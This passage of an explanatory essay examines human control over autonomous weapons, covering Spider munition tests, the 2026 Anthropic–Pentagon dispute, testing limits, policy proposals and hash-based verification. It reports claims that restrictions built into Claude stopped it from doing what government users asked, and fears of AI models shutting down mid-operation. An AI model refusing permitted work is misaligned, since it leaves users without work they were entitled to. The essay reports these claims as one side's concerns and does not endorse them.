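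Then the Army introduced a new remote control unit. In October 2018 the unit completed 59 per cent of its missions without an essential failure, against a requirement of 91 per cent. Spider helped respond to only 60 per cent of intrusions. In earlier development tests, the control unit had become too slow to deal with intruders after 15 days of continuous use, half the required period. DOT&E also found that electronic warfare could exploit weaknesses in the system, and that leaders did not trust the system.

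The Army knew about some of the problems before the 2018 test. According to DOT&E's *Spider Increment 1A M7E1 Network Command Munition*, it made no software changes that year to fix them and dealt with several by changing operating procedures and manuals. After the test, DOT&E recommended fixing the software instead of relying on soldiers' training.

Spider's record shows that an army can field a munition that waits for a human command, and that an upgrade can undo reliability shown in an earlier test. It is much weaker evidence about wrong strikes, because the published results cover missions, equipment failures and intrusions, but not how often an operator fired at someone who should have been spared. The samples are also small, and 15 successes in 16 missions are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

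### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also central to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although the two sides worried about different failures. In February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

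The Pentagon held that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its operations. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle", as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported. Michael said the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for particular uses, such as missile defence, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD.

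Courts have divided over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). It found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted occasions when restrictions built into Claude, Anthropic's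 AI model, had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The August ruling discusses one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

For a pause-and-verify requirement, Anthropic's fear translates to mistaken strikes and the Pentagon's to weapons that wrongly hold fire. One series of trials could measure both errors if it included people who are surrendering and people who are fighting. But neither side has publicly given a rate for either error, and Manual 5000.101 does not cover generative models such as Claude. The courts were deciding whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully, so their rulings do not settle whether Claude could run a weapon safely.

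A commander can plan around a weapon that always holds fire in thick fog, but not around one that sometimes stops for reasons nobody understands. The Pentagon's concern therefore suggests that the requirement should list the circumstances in which the weapon will hold fire, and that testers should count any hold outside that list as a failure.

### Turning test results into conditions of use

The simplest way to use test results is to allow a weapon to attack only in conditions where it has met the limit. Passing in clear daylight would not permit it to attack at night. In this invented example, the limit is 1 missed surrender in 100.

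| Condition | Surrenders tested | Missed | Highest plausible rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Allow |
| Hazy day | 600 | 4 | 1.5% | Don't allow |
| Clear night | 100 | 0 | 3% | Test further |
| Thick fog | 0 | – | Unknown | Don't allow |

On the hazy day, the weapon missed fewer than 1 in 100 surrenders, but the test was too small to rule out a higher true rate. At night it made no mistakes, but there is still too little evidence to conclude that its true error rate is low.

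Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate reduce the number of chances it has to make a mistake. If a weapon strikes 1 in 1,000 of the surrendering people it encounters, a swarm of these weapons that encounters 500 has about a 40 per cent chance of striking at least one. A timer and a map boundary are also among the easiest limits to build into a weapon and test.

A weapon can measure light and contrast, so it can stop attacking if fog arrives after activation. It would find it much harder to establish whether civilians are present, since they may be indoors or under trees. Someone would have to confirm their absence shortly before activation, and the permission should expire quickly if people can enter the area.

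Narrow conditions also make testing feasible. If the rule allowed attacks on people only in clear daylight and from one tested distance, the 60 combinations would fall to five, one for each way of surrendering. The number of error-free trials needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would fall from 180,000 to 15,000.

### Which targets and places to allow

In 2006 John Canning, a US Navy weapons engineer, proposed that autonomous weapons should attack the enemy's weapons, not the soldiers using them, and that only people should target people. This works well for an unmanned radar. It protects a tank crew much less, because they will probably die with the tank even if they were about to climb out and surrender. Few weapons are precise enough to hit a rifle without harming the person holding it.

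Sparrow's distinction between tight and long leashes depends more on how the attack unfolds than on what the target is made of. His approach covers a risk that Canning's does not, but it doesn't give drafters an exact limit on time or distance.

The ICRC combines both kinds of limit. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where civilians are absent, with limits on area, duration and the number of strikes. The ban on targeting people has a great practical advantage over a pause-and-verify requirement, because nobody has to prove that software can recognise a surrender. But the ban would rule out even a weapon that had passed 180,000 trials, and the ICRC's legal argument gives it little reason to make an exception.

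Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, reject a single rule for every weapon. Writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, they use five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
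3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks without further human involvement.

The first two levels are their default. Level 3, which corresponds to operator approval, would need an internationally agreed exception, which they would consider for targets that planners have mapped in advance or where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4, which includes a timed delay, might be acceptable for defending places and vehicles with people in them. Level 5, which includes a weapon that relies only on a self-check, would never be acceptable. They would favour stricter control of weapons that circle over an area, use learned decision-making or operate in a swarm.

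This scheme is the most useful one for a drafter because it links the type of check to the target, the place and the weapon's behaviour. But its exception for places without civilians needs an addition. A trench with no civilians may still hold soldiers who are trying to surrender, so approval at level 3 should include a check for soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph published by the US Army War College, argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. It concludes that the Pentagon should focus less on what an operator can do after activation. Deveraux proposes four "pillars": certifying the people who plan and use these weapons, defining who may authorise them, restricting the weapons' use, and holding commanders accountable when something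 goes wrong. He applies these pillars to three missions: hunting critical targets, protecting against attack and denying ground to the enemy.

He prefers a checklist for each mission to sweeping limits, and thinks legal planning by trained and certified staff can supply the judgement needed to launch. A commander could presumably include a pause in that checklist, but the four pillars do not require one. The weakness is clearest when a weapon is used to deny ground, the traditional job of mines. Even good planners who choose where the weapon waits cannot know whether a soldier who arrives three days later will have given up.

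Deveraux's accountability proposals would improve any of the other schemes. He wants formal procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks, possibly with a database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation accidents. These reports would give testers evidence about real surrenders, which trials with actors cannot provide.

| Proposal | Searching for soldiers | Attacking a tank | Shooting down a missile |
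|---|---|---|---|
| Canning | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sparrow | Very doubtful on a long leash | Depends on the leash | No surrender to recognise |
| ICRC | Banned | Allowed within strict limits | Allowed within strict limits |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A person chooses the target | A person chooses, or approves under an exception | A person can stop the attack |
| Deveraux | Depends on the mission plan | Depends on the mission plan | Treated as people and machines working together |

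### Exemptions for missile defence

All five approaches allow for missile defence, but they differ on how much human control should remain. A badly written exemption could cover far more than missiles.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest one of the narrowest versions. The system would have to be supervised by a person and defend an occupied place or vehicle against projectiles that arrive too fast for a human decision. If there is time for a human decision, the system should wait for one and fire without it only when safety requires. They would never allow autonomous attacks on people.

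This amounts to a timed delay whose length depends on the threat. The ship's gun in the earlier example could give its operator up to 28 seconds to approve or refuse before firing by itself. If the missile appeared much closer, the gun might fire at once.

Michael's examples show where such a rule would matter. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile using Golden Dome, a planned missile defence programme that would put weapons in space. He argues that a human operator may not be able to identify the target by eye, and that an automatic response in space carries little risk. Both points are reasonable, but 90 seconds is long enough for a person to stop an obvious mistake. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. This also has a strong defensive purpose, but a laser near the ground might hit a crewed aircraft,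 so it would not meet the stricter test suggested by the Patriot shootdowns. A person should decide whether to fire it whenever there is time.

If a gun can fire at both missiles and people on a beach, the exemption should cover only its missile mode, and an operator should not be able to switch modes by accident.

### Whether outsiders could confirm compliance

Suppose a state promises that its drones will never attack a person without approval. An inspector who examines a drone can find a camera, a radio and a processor, but a drone that could attack by itself would have them too. Gubrud and Altmann write that changing a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that the software has no such option, and think states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

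They take some comfort from the large test programmes that powerful autonomous weapons would need, which would be hard to hide. This is less reassuring for a pause-and-verify requirement, because a state could openly develop and test a working weapon with the check in place, then remove the check with an update.

Their alternative is to verify individual attacks afterwards, using sealed records:

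1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
2. A monitoring device of publicly known design calculates a hash of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit.
3. The device stores the hash with the time of the command and sends both to a similar device on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires.
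4. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If there is good reason to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

The state keeps its military secrets, since a hash reveals nothing about the attack. If the command came before the shot and the record matches the hash, that is good evidence that somebody at that console ordered the strike. The scheme could not prove that the operator thought about the decision, but the recording would show what was on the screen and for how long.

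The design fits a reusable armed vehicle better than a loitering munition, which destroys its own monitoring device on impact. The munition could send a hash of its last images before it hits. A standard hash is 256 bits long, so it could get through a badly jammed link. For a self-check, the record should also include the sensor readings, the result and the software version. Investigators could then run that version on the same readings to check whether it gives the same result.

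Cheap drones are a greater problem. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon and allow regular inspections. This is conceivable for a few hundred large aircraft, but very hard to imagine for the few-hundred-dollar drones that small workshops build near the front. A state could also keep an unregistered stock, and someone who finds fragments after an attack may be unable to show which drone they came from.

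Hardware could make cheating harder. The circuit that arms the warhead could require a signed approval code from the operator's console, so changing the targeting software alone would not remove the check. Inspectors could test a random sample of fuses. A determined state could still replace the circuit across its whole stock, or program computers at many consoles to issue the approvals. But more people would then know about the cheating, and there would be more altered equipment for inspectors to find. This method works only for operator approval, because if the weapon checked itself, the software that decides whether to fire would also issue the code.
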